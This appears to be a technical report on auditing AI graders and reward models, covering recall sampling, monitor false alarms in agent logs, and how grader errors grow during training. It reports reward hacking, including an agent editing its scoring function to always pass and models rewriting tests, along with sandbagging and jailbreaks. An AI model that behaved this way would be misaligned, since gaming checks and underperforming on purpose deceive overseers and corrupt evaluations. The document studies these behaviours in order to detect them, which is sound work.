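A limit of 0.1% can still allow a lot of harm. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare behaviors* gives the example of a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training, that fails in thousands of tests but works after a million attempts in real use. Three thousand failed attempts are compatible with 1,000 successes in a million. The researchers estimated the probability that various prompts would produce a harmful response, then extrapolated from the few harmful responses seen before deployment to the rarer ones that might follow. This takes far fewer tests, but it assumes that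 rare failures follow the same pattern as more common ones.

### A full audit of a million outputs

Suppose a grader has judged a million outputs and flagged 2,000. Annotators read all 2,000 and find that 900 are harmful, so precision is 45%. To calculate recall, the auditor also has to know how many harmful outputs are among the other 998,000.

The auditor draws 3,000 of these at random, and annotators find no harmful ones. By the rule of three, up to 0.1% of the unflagged outputs could still be harmful, or 998 in total. The audit therefore shows only that recall is at least

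900 / (900 + 998) = 47%

Recall may well be much higher, but 3,000 labels are too few to rule out that the grader misses half of all harmful outputs. If annotators had found one harmful output in the sample, the best estimate would be about 333 missed outputs and a recall of 73%, with a lower limit of 36%.

To show that recall is at least 90%, the auditor has to show that the grader missed no more than 100 harmful outputs. That is about one in 10,000 of the unflagged ones, so it takes about 30,000 clean labels. In general, with U unflagged outputs and H harmful outputs among the flags, showing a recall of R takes about

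n = 3 · U · R / ( H · (1 − R) )

The table also gives the chance that the whole sample is clean if the grader's true recall is 99%.

| Recall to show | Most missed outputs allowed | Clean labels needed | Chance of a clean sample |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 80% | 225 | 13,300 | 89% |
| 90% | 100 | 29,900 | 76% |
| 95% | 47 | 63,200 | 56% |

A grader with a true recall of 95% would have about a 24% chance of having no misses in the 29,900 labels needed to show 90% recall. An auditor who expects a few misses should plan a larger sample that allows for them.

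### Sampling by score

The outputs that a grader wrongly passed probably often scored close to the cut-off, so an auditor can label a larger share of the outputs near it. As with actively selected pairs, the auditor then uses weights to correct for the uneven sampling. A harmful output that had a chance π of being selected counts as 1/π harmful outputs. This is the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, which is unbiased even when the scores are poor, as long as π is never zero.

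Suppose the grader in the example missed 100 harmful outputs. Ninety are among 18,000 that scored just below the cut-off, and ten are among the other 980,000. The auditor labels 3,000 from each group. In the first group π is 1/6, so the sample will contain about 15 harmful outputs, and each counts as six, for a total of about 90. The sample from the second group will contain none in 97% of audits. The auditor would typically estimate 90 missed outputs and a recall of 91%, close to the true 90%. A simple random sample of 6,000 unflagged outputs would most likely have contained no harmful ones.

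In the other 3% of audits, the second sample contains a harmful output. It counts as 327, and estimated recall drops to about 68%.

This method hardly improves the lower limit on recall. Even if all 3,000 outputs labelled from the second group are harmless, the group could still contain 980 harmful ones, so recall could be as low as about 46%. The method is efficient when few harmful outputs get safe-looking scores, but checking this takes the same tens of thousands of labels as before. The grader's own scores are also a poor guide to harm it does not detect. Using scores from a different model reduces that problem, unless that model misses the same kind of harm.

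A developer who can generate new outputs can use a related method called importance sampling. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* uses it to estimate how likely a model is to answer a given prompt harmfully. The method draws outputs from a different distribution that makes harmful answers more common, then weights each output to correct for the change. If a particular harmful answer is 100 times as likely under the new distribution, each occurrence of it counts as a hundredth.

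*SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) builds on subset simulation, which breaks a small probability into several larger ones. For example, a tenth of outputs might pass a first threshold of riskiness, a tenth of those a second, and a tenth of those might be harmful. The overall rate would then be 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 1,000. With 300 independent samples at each stage, the typical error is about 30% of the true rate. Direct sampling would need about 11,000 samples to do as well. But a harmful output that fails an early threshold is never counted. Classical subset simulation needs a hand-made measure of riskiness, while *SCARCE* uses embeddings.

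Both methods estimate how often a policy behaves badly, not how often a grader detects the bad behavior. If the grader's labels determine which outputs count as harmful, the estimate leaves out any harmful outputs the grader misses.

### Keeping every known positive

When the true cases are already known, an auditor can keep all of them and sample only from the rest. *AMLworld-Compact* (Nitarach, Ngampornsukswadi and colleagues, 2026) does this for a test of money-laundering detection based on synthetic bank transactions. One of its two test sets has 1,015,669 transactions, of which 1,251 (0.12%) are illicit. A language model needs a separate prompt for each transaction, so a full test takes over a million prompts.

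The team kept every illicit transaction and added twice as many legitimate ones, for a total of 3,753. They scored the legitimate transactions with other detection models, kept all 363 that looked most suspicious, and sampled the rest at random from three groups of differing difficulty.

Weighting the small set restores the proportions of the full test. For example, a grader that flagged everything would have a precision of 33.3% on the small set without weights, but 0.12% with them, the same as on the full test.

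Recall is the same on the small set as on the full one, because the small set includes every illicit transaction. Precision and F1, which combines precision and recall, are only estimates. The researchers tested the method on detection models they had not used to choose the sample. The typical error in F1 was at most 2.6 percentage points, compared with 4.4 to 7.4 points when they chose the legitimate transactions completely at random.

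The 95% intervals for F1 were still 27 to 55 points wide. They were wider than necessary, since they contained the true value at least 99.6% of the time, but a single false alarm can change the estimate a lot. Each legitimate transaction sampled from outside the suspicious group stands for about 474 others on average. If a detector catches 1,000 illicit transactions and raises 100 false alarms, all in the suspicious group, its precision is 91%. One more false alarm, on a transaction sampled from outside that group, would lower the estimated precision to about 64%.

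Nitarach and colleagues also tested seven language models. When the prompt contained no worked examples, six of them caught at least 97.8% of the illicit transactions, but with about the same precision as flagging everything. This is a good reason never to report recall alone. The result is weaker evidence about the models' ability, because the prompts did not identify the transaction to judge, and 324 of the 3,753 prompts omitted it.

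The method needs fewer prompts but no fewer human labels, because it starts with a complete set of correct labels. A safety team has only the harmful outputs it has already found, for example through user reports or an earlier grader. It can measure a new grader's recall on those outputs exactly, but they exclude any harmful outputs that nobody noticed, and the new grader may well miss those too.

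### Searching for likely positives

An auditor with only a few known positives can use them to search for more. OpenAI has a method called LASER (2026), short for "Logistic Augmented Sampling over Embeddings, Recursively", which combines logistic classifiers with reasoning models to find data worth evaluating. A logistic classifier calculates a weighted sum of the numbers in a text's embedding and converts it into a probability. A search that combines the two could work like this:

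1. People label a few dozen outputs, and the auditor trains a classifier on them.
2. The classifier scores all the outputs, which is cheap once their embeddings exist.
3. A reasoning model judges the highest-scoring outputs, and people check its verdicts.
4. The auditor adds the new labels to the old ones, retrains the classifier and searches again.

Such classifiers can work with very few labels. Buckmann and Hill, in *Improving text classification*, tested them on 17 sentence-classification tasks using embeddings from a small language model. With tens of labelled examples, the classifiers often matched or beat a large language model. However, sorting sentences into two to four categories is easier to learn from a few examples than recognising a harm that occurs once in 1,000 outputs and takes many forms.

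A search can show that a type of failure exists, supply examples and give a minimum for the total number, but it cannot show how common the failure is or what share the grader catches. Suppose half of all harmful outputs are blatant and half are subtle, and the grader catches 95% of the blatant ones and 25% of the subtle ones. Its overall recall is 60%. If nine in ten of the outputs the search finds are blatant, the grader's recall on them will be 88%.

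If outputs were drawn at random, with a higher probability for those the classifier scores higher, the search would become a form of weighted sampling and have the same difficulty with low-scoring outputs.

### Constructed test cases

A developer can also create harmful cases on purpose. The developer then knows what verdict to expect, although people still need to check that each case came out as intended. With 385 constructed cases, an auditor can measure a recall of about 90% to within 3 percentage points, without searching through hundreds of thousands of ordinary outputs. Constructed cases also let a developer test a grader on a kind of harm that has not yet occurred. A grader that misses a blatant constructed case will probably miss similar real ones.

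Good test results carry over to real use less reliably. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, warn that hand-written and synthetic prompts can be narrow, unrepresentative or recognisable as tests. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, measured how easily such tests can be distinguished from real use. They used Petri, an automated tool that sets up situations in which a model might misbehave. In tests for reward hacking, Petri's transcripts had a "realism win rate" of 4.6% against real ones. Giving Petri real system prompts, tool definitions and code raised the rate to 32.8%, still below the 50% expected if the two were indistinguishable.

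A grader's recall on constructed cases may therefore differ from its recall in use, because the constructed cases may be easier to detect or contain a different mix of failures. Even within one dataset, recall can vary a lot with the type of case. *HACKTRACE* (2026) tested ways of detecting reward hacking by models that write code. With the cut-off set to allow 1% false positives, one detector caught 92% of all the shortcuts, but only 71% in the part of the data where the model could edit the tests. A developer whose models often have that kind of access should expect recall near 71%.

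Constructed cases also can't be used to estimate prevalence, since the developer decides how many to make. Calculating precision from them therefore requires a separate estimate of prevalence.

### High agreement can hide missed errors

A grader may agree with people on nearly everything and still miss most of the rare cases. Two studies measured this outside safety, one using faulty test questions and the other using bad feedback on students' code.

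*LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (Tang and Qu, 2026) examined tests made of sentence pairs in which one sentence is supposed to be grammatical and the other not. About 20 people had judged each of 348 English pairs. For 19 pairs, at most half of these people chose the sentence that the test's designers had marked as correct, so the study counted those pairs as faulty. Three language models, and a panel that took their majority vote, then judged which sentence in each pair was better.

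The models and the panel agreed with the human majority on 93.7% to 95.3% of the pairs. Majorities of five people agreed with the remaining judges on 93.4%. But the models and the panel found only 9% to 20% of the faulty pairs, compared with 47% for a single person. Accepting every answer in the key would give about 94.5% agreement but find no faulty pairs.

The recall figures are imprecise because there were only 19 faulty pairs. On a Quebec French test with 112 faulty pairs, the models and the panel did better, finding 38% to 46% of them, while a single person found 50%. Asking the models to rate each sentence separately raised recall on the English pairs to between 38% and 52%. But across the two languages, it also made them flag 5% to 23% of the pairs whose answers at least three quarters of people supported.

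*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 14 language models could check feedback on 366 incorrect programs by high-school students. Language models had also written the feedback, and human experts had labelled the items from six of them. About 7.5% of these items were invalid. Most of the checking models recognised over 96% of the valid items but under 25% of the invalid ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro found the largest share of invalid items, 53.5%, but also rejected more valid ones than any other model.

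Combining the 14 models helped only a little. A majority vote found 19.2% of the invalid items. Rejecting an item when at least four models marked it invalid raised this to 30.9%. All 14 models missed the same 26% of the invalid items (a figure caption in the paper gives about 29%), so no way of counting their votes could have found more than about three quarters. Most of these models are now old, and newer ones may do better.

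Jain and colleagues could still estimate how often each model's feedback was valid by using the human labels to estimate the checkers' error rates and correct for them. With labelled feedback from five models, their estimate for a sixth was off by at most 1.2 percentage points. The correction makes the overall estimate more accurate, but it does not identify the invalid items that every checker missed.

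Audits can have the same weakness when they include few cases that the grader passed. In *HACKTRACE*, a person who had not seen the judge's verdicts labelled 305 records of models' work and disagreed with the existing labels on only nine. But only 30 of those records came from the group that simple rules had classed as free of shortcuts and that the judge had never examined. Even if all 30 were free of shortcuts, up to about 10% of that group could still contain one, by the rule of three. The audit is therefore much better evidence that the flagged shortcuts were real than that the rules missed few shortcuts.

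### False alarms in agent logs

The more false alarms there are, the more flags people have to read. This problem is especially serious with AI agents, whose logs can be extremely long. In its 2026 investigation of a hack known as the Hugging Face incident, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had about 1,300 agent transcripts to examine, some of them millions of tokens long. It spent about $400,000 using other AI models to analyse the evidence and warned that those models might have made errors it had not caught.

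In *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (2026), Andy Hall and Dan Thompson gave five models agent transcripts from an earlier METR dataset and asked them to find misbehaviour. With the cut-off set to allow 5% false positives, the strongest models caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging, in which an agent deliberately performs below its ability. Every model caught one agent that had edited the function scoring its work to always return a passing grade.

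These recall figures depend on how METR assembled *MALT* (2025), a dataset of 10,919 transcripts. METR found naturally occurring misbehaviour through unusual scores, keyword searches and manual review, and produced other examples by telling models to misbehave. Most of the sandbagging examples came from such instructions, which METR then edited out of the models' reasoning. The recall on natural cases therefore leaves out any that METR's search missed, and the recall on sandbagging was measured mostly on cases that METR prompted.

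When misbehaviour is rare, a monitor with a 5% false-positive rate flags many more harmless logs than real cases. The table assumes a million logs and a monitor with 95% recall.

| Share of logs with misbehaviour | False-positive rate | True flags | False alarms | Precision |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2% | 5% | 19,000 | 49,000 | 28% |
| 2% | 1% | 19,000 | 9,800 | 66% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 950 | 49,950 | 1.9% |
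| 0.1% | 1% | 950 | 9,990 | 8.7% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 950 | 999 | 49% |

In the third row, people would have to read about 50,900 logs to find 950 cases. For comparison, METR's dataset includes 2,690 manually reviewed transcripts. Raising the cut-off would reduce false alarms, but the monitor would also miss more real cases. Hall and Thompson conclude that these models are not yet suitable when it is essential to catch nearly every case, but are very useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is.

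The second part of that conclusion holds better for common behaviours than for rare ones. Estimating prevalence from the number of flags requires subtracting the false alarms. If 2% of logs contain misbehaviour, an error of half a percentage point in the assumed false-positive rate moves the estimate by about half a point. Measuring a false-positive rate of 5% to within half a point takes about 7,300 labelled logs without misbehaviour. If only 0.1% of logs contain misbehaviour, an error of 0.1 points can double the estimate or reduce it to zero, and keeping the error below that takes about 182,000 such logs.

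Labelling a random sample of the flags takes far fewer labels than labelling a random sample of all the logs. At a prevalence of 0.1%, people would need to label about 5,400 of the flags in the third row to find 100 real cases, compared with 100,000 logs drawn at random. The auditor could then estimate how many real cases the monitor had caught to within about 20%. The cases it missed would be among the 949,100 logs it had not flagged, and the auditor would need a separate random sample of those logs to put an upper limit on the number missed.

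## Does the way a grader was trained change what its audit costs?

The way a grader was trained does not change how many labels it takes to audit it with a random sample. Two graders that are both right about 90% of the time each need about 385 audit labels for a margin of 3 percentage points, even if one was trained on 30,000 comparisons and the other has only a written prompt. But training does affect which labels the auditor can still use and which faults to look for. Fine-tuned graders can also lose accuracy when newer models replace the ones they were trained to judge, and the developer then has to audit them again.

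### Labels that tuning has used up

Labels used to choose a prompt count as training labels, and *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) warns social scientists against using them to report final quality. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) built a judge to score how faithfully a text reports a set of facts. They labelled 540 outputs for tuning the prompt and held back another 108 for the audit.

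The researchers tuned the prompt with DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview as the judge. Its agreement with the human labels, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, was 0.555 on the tuning set and 0.350 on the held-out set. Kimi K3, using the same prompt, scored 0.712 and 0.711. The researchers suspect the prompt had overfitted to DeepSeek's behaviour on the tuning set. This is uncertain with only 108 labels, and chance could explain the fall in DeepSeek's exact matches from 54.8% to 48.1%. However, the other judges all had more exact matches on the held-out set, so that set was probably not harder.

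The team then chose Kimi partly because of its held-out result, which strictly turned those 108 labels into training labels too.

An auditor has to hold out whole prompts, because even with new responses, reusing training questions can make a grader look better than it is. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, fine-tuned three judges with 8 to 24 billion parameters to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. On competition maths, the judges did worse on new questions than on new responses to their training questions in 17 of 18 settings, by up to 10.2 points.

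A developer with a fixed number of labels has to decide how many to spend on tuning. Ye, Zhao and Wang (2025), in *Fine-Tune, Then Rectify*, work out the best split when the goal is to estimate an average. The developer tunes a model on s of the n labels and uses the other n − s to correct its estimates by prediction-powered inference. With plenty of unlabelled cases, the variance of the result is about

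(a · s^−α + b) / (n − s)

The numerator is the variance of the tuned model's errors, which falls towards a floor, b, as s grows. The denominator shrinks with every label used for tuning. Tuning is worthwhile only if the model explains a larger share of the variance in the human labels than the share of those labels used to tune it.

In a test on estimating the average expert rating of wines from written reviews, the fitted values were a = 11.06, α = 0.318 and b = 2.17. With these values, the best share for tuning was about 10% of 10,000 labels and, by the same formula, would be about 14% of 1,000. The method needed 48% to 54% fewer labels than averaging human ratings for the same accuracy. The tuning shares minimise the error of one measurement, so a developer who also wants to train a policy with the grader might reasonably use a larger share of labels for tuning.

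Cross-fitting lets the developer use each label for both tuning and checking the grader. The developer could divide the labels into five parts, tune five versions of the grader on four parts each, and check each version on the part it has not seen. This takes five rounds of tuning, and it measures the five temporary versions rather than a final one tuned on all the labels. The method also fails if a person reads all the labels before writing the prompt.

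### Faults inherited from the data and the base model

Preference-model pretraining combines data from people with different preferences. Movva et al., in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, found that Reddit users like jokes and informality, while the annotators of Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data dislike them. Visitors to Chatbot Arena tended to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic content. A reward model trained on data from several such groups may retain some of each group's preferences, and its average accuracy will not show which ones.

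One way to look for them is to compare reward models with each other. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used ten leading open reward models to score answers to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They tried every token in each model's vocabulary as an answer, about 128,000 for models based on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those based on Gemma. The highest-scoring answers differed even between models from the same developer. Most models also scored common words higher than rare ones.

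The team then had the models rank about 7,500 people, things and concepts that visitors to a public website had already ranked through 1.8 million votes. The rank correlation averaged 0.55 between two reward models and 0.29 between a reward model and the human ranking. "Black people" came about 200th in the human ranking but averaged about 6,600th in the models' rankings, possibly as a side effect of training against harmful content. The voters were not a representative sample, and scores for one-word answers may not carry over to full responses. But the search needed no new human labels, and it gives an auditor specific things to test.

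Part of the difference comes from the base language model. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, trained Llama and Gemma reward models on identical comparisons. The Llama version ranked words about achievement higher, while the Gemma version ranked words about relationships higher. Shrinking this gap took roughly 100,000 comparisons, and a Qwen version still differed from both after that many. A reward model trained on fewer labels may therefore keep more of its base model's leanings. An audit of one reward model also cannot replace an audit of another trained on the same labels.

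Trying to remove a known bias can create the opposite one. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) lengthened correct answers to school maths problems from about 170 words to 480. An older reward model favoured the longer answers. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the data to remove a preference for length, became more likely to choose a short wrong answer over a long correct one. In a separate test, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer began with an expression of doubt.

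Those tests needed no human labels because the answers were known, but tests of matters of taste do need them. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested habits such as jargon, vagueness and wordiness, and found that preference models' choices differed from the human majority's in 39.4% of cases.

### What a written standard tells the auditor

A judge's written standard can also be used as a list of things to test. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to turn Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models into separate rubric items, splitting any item that combined two behaviours. An auditor could build test cases for each item. Some behaviours cannot be tested this way. The project left out deliberate underperformance because a grader cannot recognise it from a single response without knowing what the model is capable of.

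The list covers only what its writers thought of. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, warns that a rubric that omits an important requirement can give misleading rewards even when the written feedback reads well. So the auditor still needs a random sample.

Any examples in the prompt also need checking. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026), a judge accepted too many answers when most of its examples were acceptances, but it did not reject too many when most were rejections. The paper recommends balancing the examples, averaging over at least four sets of them, and comparing the judge's decisions with people's on each kind of data it will be used for.

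### ARGO: turning a reward model into a rubric

A scalar reward model comes with no such list, but a developer can try to reconstruct one. Findeis et al. (2025), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, compressed preference datasets into short written principles. Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, applied a similar idea to OpenAI's reward models. Their method, ARGO (Automated Rubric Grader Optimization), trains a language model by reinforcement learning to write rubrics. Each round has four steps:

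1. The model writes a number of candidate rubrics.
2. A fixed judge applies each rubric to pairs of responses. A rubric scores higher the closer the judge's preference probabilities are to the reward model's.
3. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring rubrics more likely.
4. The system revises the rubric-writing prompt in light of the previous attempts.

This takes no new human labels, because the reward model supplies them. The team applied ARGO to two reward models, one trained on the preferences of people similar to ordinary ChatGPT users and the other on the preferences of experts who knew OpenAI's policies better.

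The rubric for the ordinary users' model put relevance and concrete results ahead of accuracy, calling such results "highly valued even if minor inaccuracies". According to the rubric, the model also gave higher scores to responses that accepted the user's premise and sounded confident, and lower scores to those that were too cautious or refused to guess, which could encourage flattery and invention. The experts' model put more weight on accuracy and following instructions, but it might not mark down a fluent reply in the wrong language. A third reward model, which scored web pages on their appearance, gave a higher score to a page with broken buttons because its layout was better.

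The rubrics describe the reward model only partially. On held-out pairs from the ordinary users' data, a judge using the rubric agreed with the reward model about 76% of the time, compared with about 64% when ARGO had learned from the users' original labels. The rubric could therefore miss some of the reward model's faults, which may appear in the remaining quarter of pairs. The 76% is also for the rubric as a whole, so it does not confirm that any single line is accurate. Agreement between the judge and the reward model also does not show that either one agrees with people.

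ARGO's output is best treated as a list of suspected biases that still need testing. To test whether the reward model favours responses that accept false premises, for example, an auditor could write pairs in which one response accepts the user's mistake and the other corrects it, and ask people which is better. With 200 independent labels, the measured share of people who prefer one kind of response has a margin of error of at most 7 percentage points. Ten such tests would take 2,000 labels, five times as many as the basic accuracy audit.

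The developer may then want to correct any biases found in testing. *RewardExplainer* (2026) created pairs in which only the worse response had been rewritten to show an unwanted habit. Retraining on these pairs reduced bias more than retraining on the same number of ordinary comparisons.

### When the policy or the judge changes

An audit measures a grader on a particular set of outputs, and a new policy produces different ones. To measure the effect, Singh and colleagues trained judges on responses from older, weaker models and tested them on responses from newer, stronger ones. On the maths problems, all three judges were 0.9 to 6.2 points less accurate on the newer responses, whichever of the three training methods was used. One change of policy could easily make an audit with a 3-point margin out of date.

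Training on the newer responses instead raised accuracy on them by 0.3 to 7.6 points. Most of the judges trained this way did slightly worse on the older responses, so the newer ones were probably not just harder to judge. Continuing to train an old judge on new responses also reduced the loss. All the labels came from known answers. The experiments tested only fine-tuned judges, so they do not show whether a prompted judge would stay accurate for longer.

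Replacing the judge costs less if the outputs stay the same. Audit labels describe the outputs, so the developer can score the new judge on the old random sample without buying more labels, as long as nobody has used the existing ones to tune or choose a judge. Labels on only the outputs that the old judge flagged are not enough to measure the new judge's precision, because the new judge will flag some outputs that nobody has labelled.

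A newer judge is not necessarily better. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, compared four sizes of Qwen3 and four successive releases of MiniMax M2 on four datasets. Of their 18 comparisons between neighbouring versions, only two showed a significant gain after correction for the number of tests, both between the two smallest Qwen models. The tests could have missed smaller improvements. On one dataset of 419 pairs, for example, if two judges disagreed on 10% of the pairs, the test would reliably detect only a difference of about 4 points or more.

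The newest MiniMax release still changed 14.7% of its verdicts on that dataset when the researchers swapped the order of the responses. Repeating this check after each upgrade requires no human labels. It is also worth saving the judge's raw outputs. In an experiment where two judges debated, the software recorded any unreadable first verdict as A. Accuracy rose by up to 32 points during the debate, but the researchers had not saved the raw text, so they could not tell how much of the rise came from unreadable verdicts.

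The choice of judge can also change a study's conclusion. Kochelka and colleagues tested whether models report false statements less faithfully than true ones. On the same outputs, the difference was 0.05 points on a five-point scale with Kimi as the judge and 0.18 with DeepSeek.

### A budget for the three routes

The training counts in this table are invented but plausible. The table shows the audit's share of all the human labels, assuming that all three graders are 90% accurate. The accuracy audit takes 385 labels. The five-audit column assumes that the policy changes four times and that each change needs a new sample, for a total of 1,925 labels. The recall audit is the one described earlier for a million outputs, in which people read 2,000 flagged outputs and about 29,900 unflagged ones to show a recall of at least 90%.

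| Route | Training labels | One accuracy audit | Five accuracy audits | One recall audit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Direct fine-tuning | 30,000 | 1% | 6% | 52% |
| Preference-model pretraining, then fine-tuning | 5,000 | 7% | 28% | 86% |
| Judge with a tuned prompt | 100 | 79% | 95% | 99.7% |

If the developer also collected new training labels each time the policy changed, the share for five audits would fall to the share for one. Each test for a particular habit would add about 200 labels however the grader was trained, though the developer of a judge would start with a better idea of which tests to run.

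The judge still needs the fewest labels in total, but the share of labels it saves depends on the audit. With one accuracy audit, it needs 485 labels, compared with 30,385 for direct fine-tuning. With one recall audit, the totals are 32,000 and 61,900, so removing nearly all the training labels cuts the total by only about half.

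## Does an audit still hold after a model has been trained against the grader?

An audit may not hold after a model has been trained against the grader. Training rewards the policy for whatever the grader scores highly, including outputs it scores highly by mistake, so an error that was rare in the audit can become common. Labelling more outputs during training can prevent this, but the choice of outputs matters. In one experiment, about 1,400 labels on well-chosen outputs almost eliminated the wrongly rewarded behaviour, while nearly twice as many on randomly chosen outputs did not.

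### How a 1% error can take over

Suppose a grader scores 99% of a policy's responses correctly. The other 1% are bad responses that it scores higher than any good one. A random audit of 385 responses would find about four of these bad responses and correctly estimate the grader's accuracy at about 99%.

The developer then has the policy write N responses to each prompt and keeps the highest-scoring one. If any of the N is overrated, the developer ends up with a bad response. The chance of that is 1 − 0.99^N.

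| Responses per prompt (N) | Chance that the selected response is bad | KL divergence from the starting policy |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1% | 0 nats |
| 10 | 10% | 1.4 nats |
| 69 | 50% | 3.2 nats |
| 100 | 63% | 3.6 nats |
| 500 | 99% | 5.2 nats |

The audit was right about the average response, but the developer uses only the selected ones.

Reinforcement learning has a similar effect. With a KL penalty of strength β, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of a response by e^(Δ/β) if that response scores Δ higher than the alternatives. If bad responses start at 1% of the output and score 5β higher than all the others, their share rises to 60%. At InstructGPT's β of 0.02, 5β is only 0.1 points. Real training usually stops well short of this optimum.

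Not every error grows like this. If the grader underrates 1% of good responses, the developer selects another good one. The size of the errors matters too. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) simulated scores that were the sum of true quality and random error, and selected the highest-scoring of N samples, with N up to 65,536. When the errors followed a normal distribution, true quality kept rising with N. When they came from a distribution that occasionally produces enormous values, selection barely improved it. An audit that only counts right and wrong verdicts can't distinguish these two cases.

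Pass-or-fail checks have a related weakness. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) studied models that rewrite a program until it passes its tests. More attempts do not make a passing program more likely to be correct, so accuracy has a ceiling. When wrong programs carried a penalty, the best number of attempts was often below 10.

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a low enough test error guarantees a good policy, but the error has to shrink in proportion to the probability of the rarest output in the data. At any fixed test error, a reward model can still lead to a bad policy if that policy's outputs are rare enough in the data. In a summary on the forum LessWrong, Fluri gives the example of a chatbot that answers harmful requests but replaces every space with a cat emoji.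 Such answers would hardly ever appear in the training data, so a reward model could overrate them without raising its test error. This worst-case result shows that such a reward model can exist, not that training is likely to produce one.

### From rare error to common behaviour

Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) observed this growth in practice in *Countdown-Code*. Their models had to combine given numbers into an expression equal to a target, but could also pass by rewriting the test. The team first fine-tuned the models on 15,599 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini that had passed the test, about 1.2% of them by cheating. The models almost never cheated at the start of reinforcement learning. By the final evaluation, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B cheated in over 96% of cases, while Llama 3.1 8B stayed near zero.

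How often a policy cheats at the start of training poorly predicts when cheating will take over. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) tracked 325 training runs on programming problems and recorded when at least half of the responses were reward hacks. Some policies that hacked more often at the start took longer to reach that point. The order of the problems, the number of responses per prompt and the learning rate all affected the timing. The paper's simulator, fitted to ten runs of a smaller model, predicted the median timing for new training set-ups with an error of 11.3%. A developer who wants such a forecast therefore needs a few trial runs as well as an audit.

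Training can spread even a slight bias in a grader. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces ChatGPT's increasingly frequent mentions of goblins to a reward for a "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets checked, that reward tended to give higher scores to responses containing "goblin" or "gremlin". The personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, and the habit also spread to responses without the personality. An ordinary accuracy audit would probably have missed the bias, because mentioning a goblin does not make an answer wrong.

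Sometimes a grader holds up. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, tested their company's grader, which estimates the probability that a maths answer is right. They found no sign of reward hacking over 100 training steps and 25,600 responses. The policy's accuracy rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, about the same result as using the answer key as the reward. But on problems that the starting policy mostly failed, the grader gave an average probability of 28% when only 17% of the answers were right. An audit on problems of ordinary difficulty would not have revealed this overestimate.

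### Auditing during training

A developer cannot detect this kind of failure from the training scores alone. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves this for a fixed pass-or-fail check. The check rewards a wrong answer that passes the same as a right one, so the training record would look identical if every passing answer were right. In one experiment, a small model had to replace a sequence of digits, but the check looked only at the last two. After ordinary training, 99.4% of the model's answers passed but 2.2% were correct. When the researchers audited a random quarter of the passing answers and used the results to correct the training, 95.2% of the model's answers were correct.

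In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked which answers to check when the budget is limited. They used GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples a group of answers to each prompt and calculates an advantage for each one. The advantage is the answer's reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

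The value of a label is how much it reduces the reinforcement of wrongly rewarded answers. For a whole group, this is the difference in the total advantage of its hacks with and without an audit, divided by the number of labels the audit takes. If k of the K answers in a group pass, each passing answer has an advantage of

√( (K − 1)(K − k) / (K·k) )

In a group of 16 answers, a passing answer's advantage is 3.75 if it is the only one to pass, 1.68 if four pass, 0.56 if twelve pass and zero if all pass. Training therefore reinforces a hack most strongly when few other answers in its group pass, so catching such a hack prevents the most harm. Answers that pass when most others fail are also more likely to be hacks. In the first five steps of the experiment, 55% to 63% of the answers labelled in such groups were hacks, compared with 44% to 46% in randomly chosen groups.

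The method has three steps:

1. Sort the groups by their number of passing answers.
2. Check every passing answer in the group with the fewest, then in the next group, until the budget runs out.
3. Give each hack a penalty. If a pass earns a and a failure earns b, a hack that the audit catches earns 2b − a.

When all the passing answers in a group are hacks, the penalty in the last step exactly reverses the push towards them. Giving those hacks the ordinary failure reward b would only remove the push, because every answer in the group would then have the same reward.

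The team tested the method on LeetCode programming problems, starting from a 4-billion-parameter model that was already hacking in about a quarter of its answers. The problems' real tests served as the audit. Each method could check a third of the passing answers at every step, and all used the same penalty. The ranges cover three runs.

| Answers checked | Hacking in the last 10 of 40 steps | Labels used |
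|---|---:|---:|
| None (one run) | 53.4% | 0 |
| Single answers at random | 45.6–55.8% | about 2,650 on average |
| Whole groups at random | 36.3–51.7% | 2,451–2,714 |
| Groups with the fewest passing answers first | 0.0–0.2% | 1,314–1,385 |

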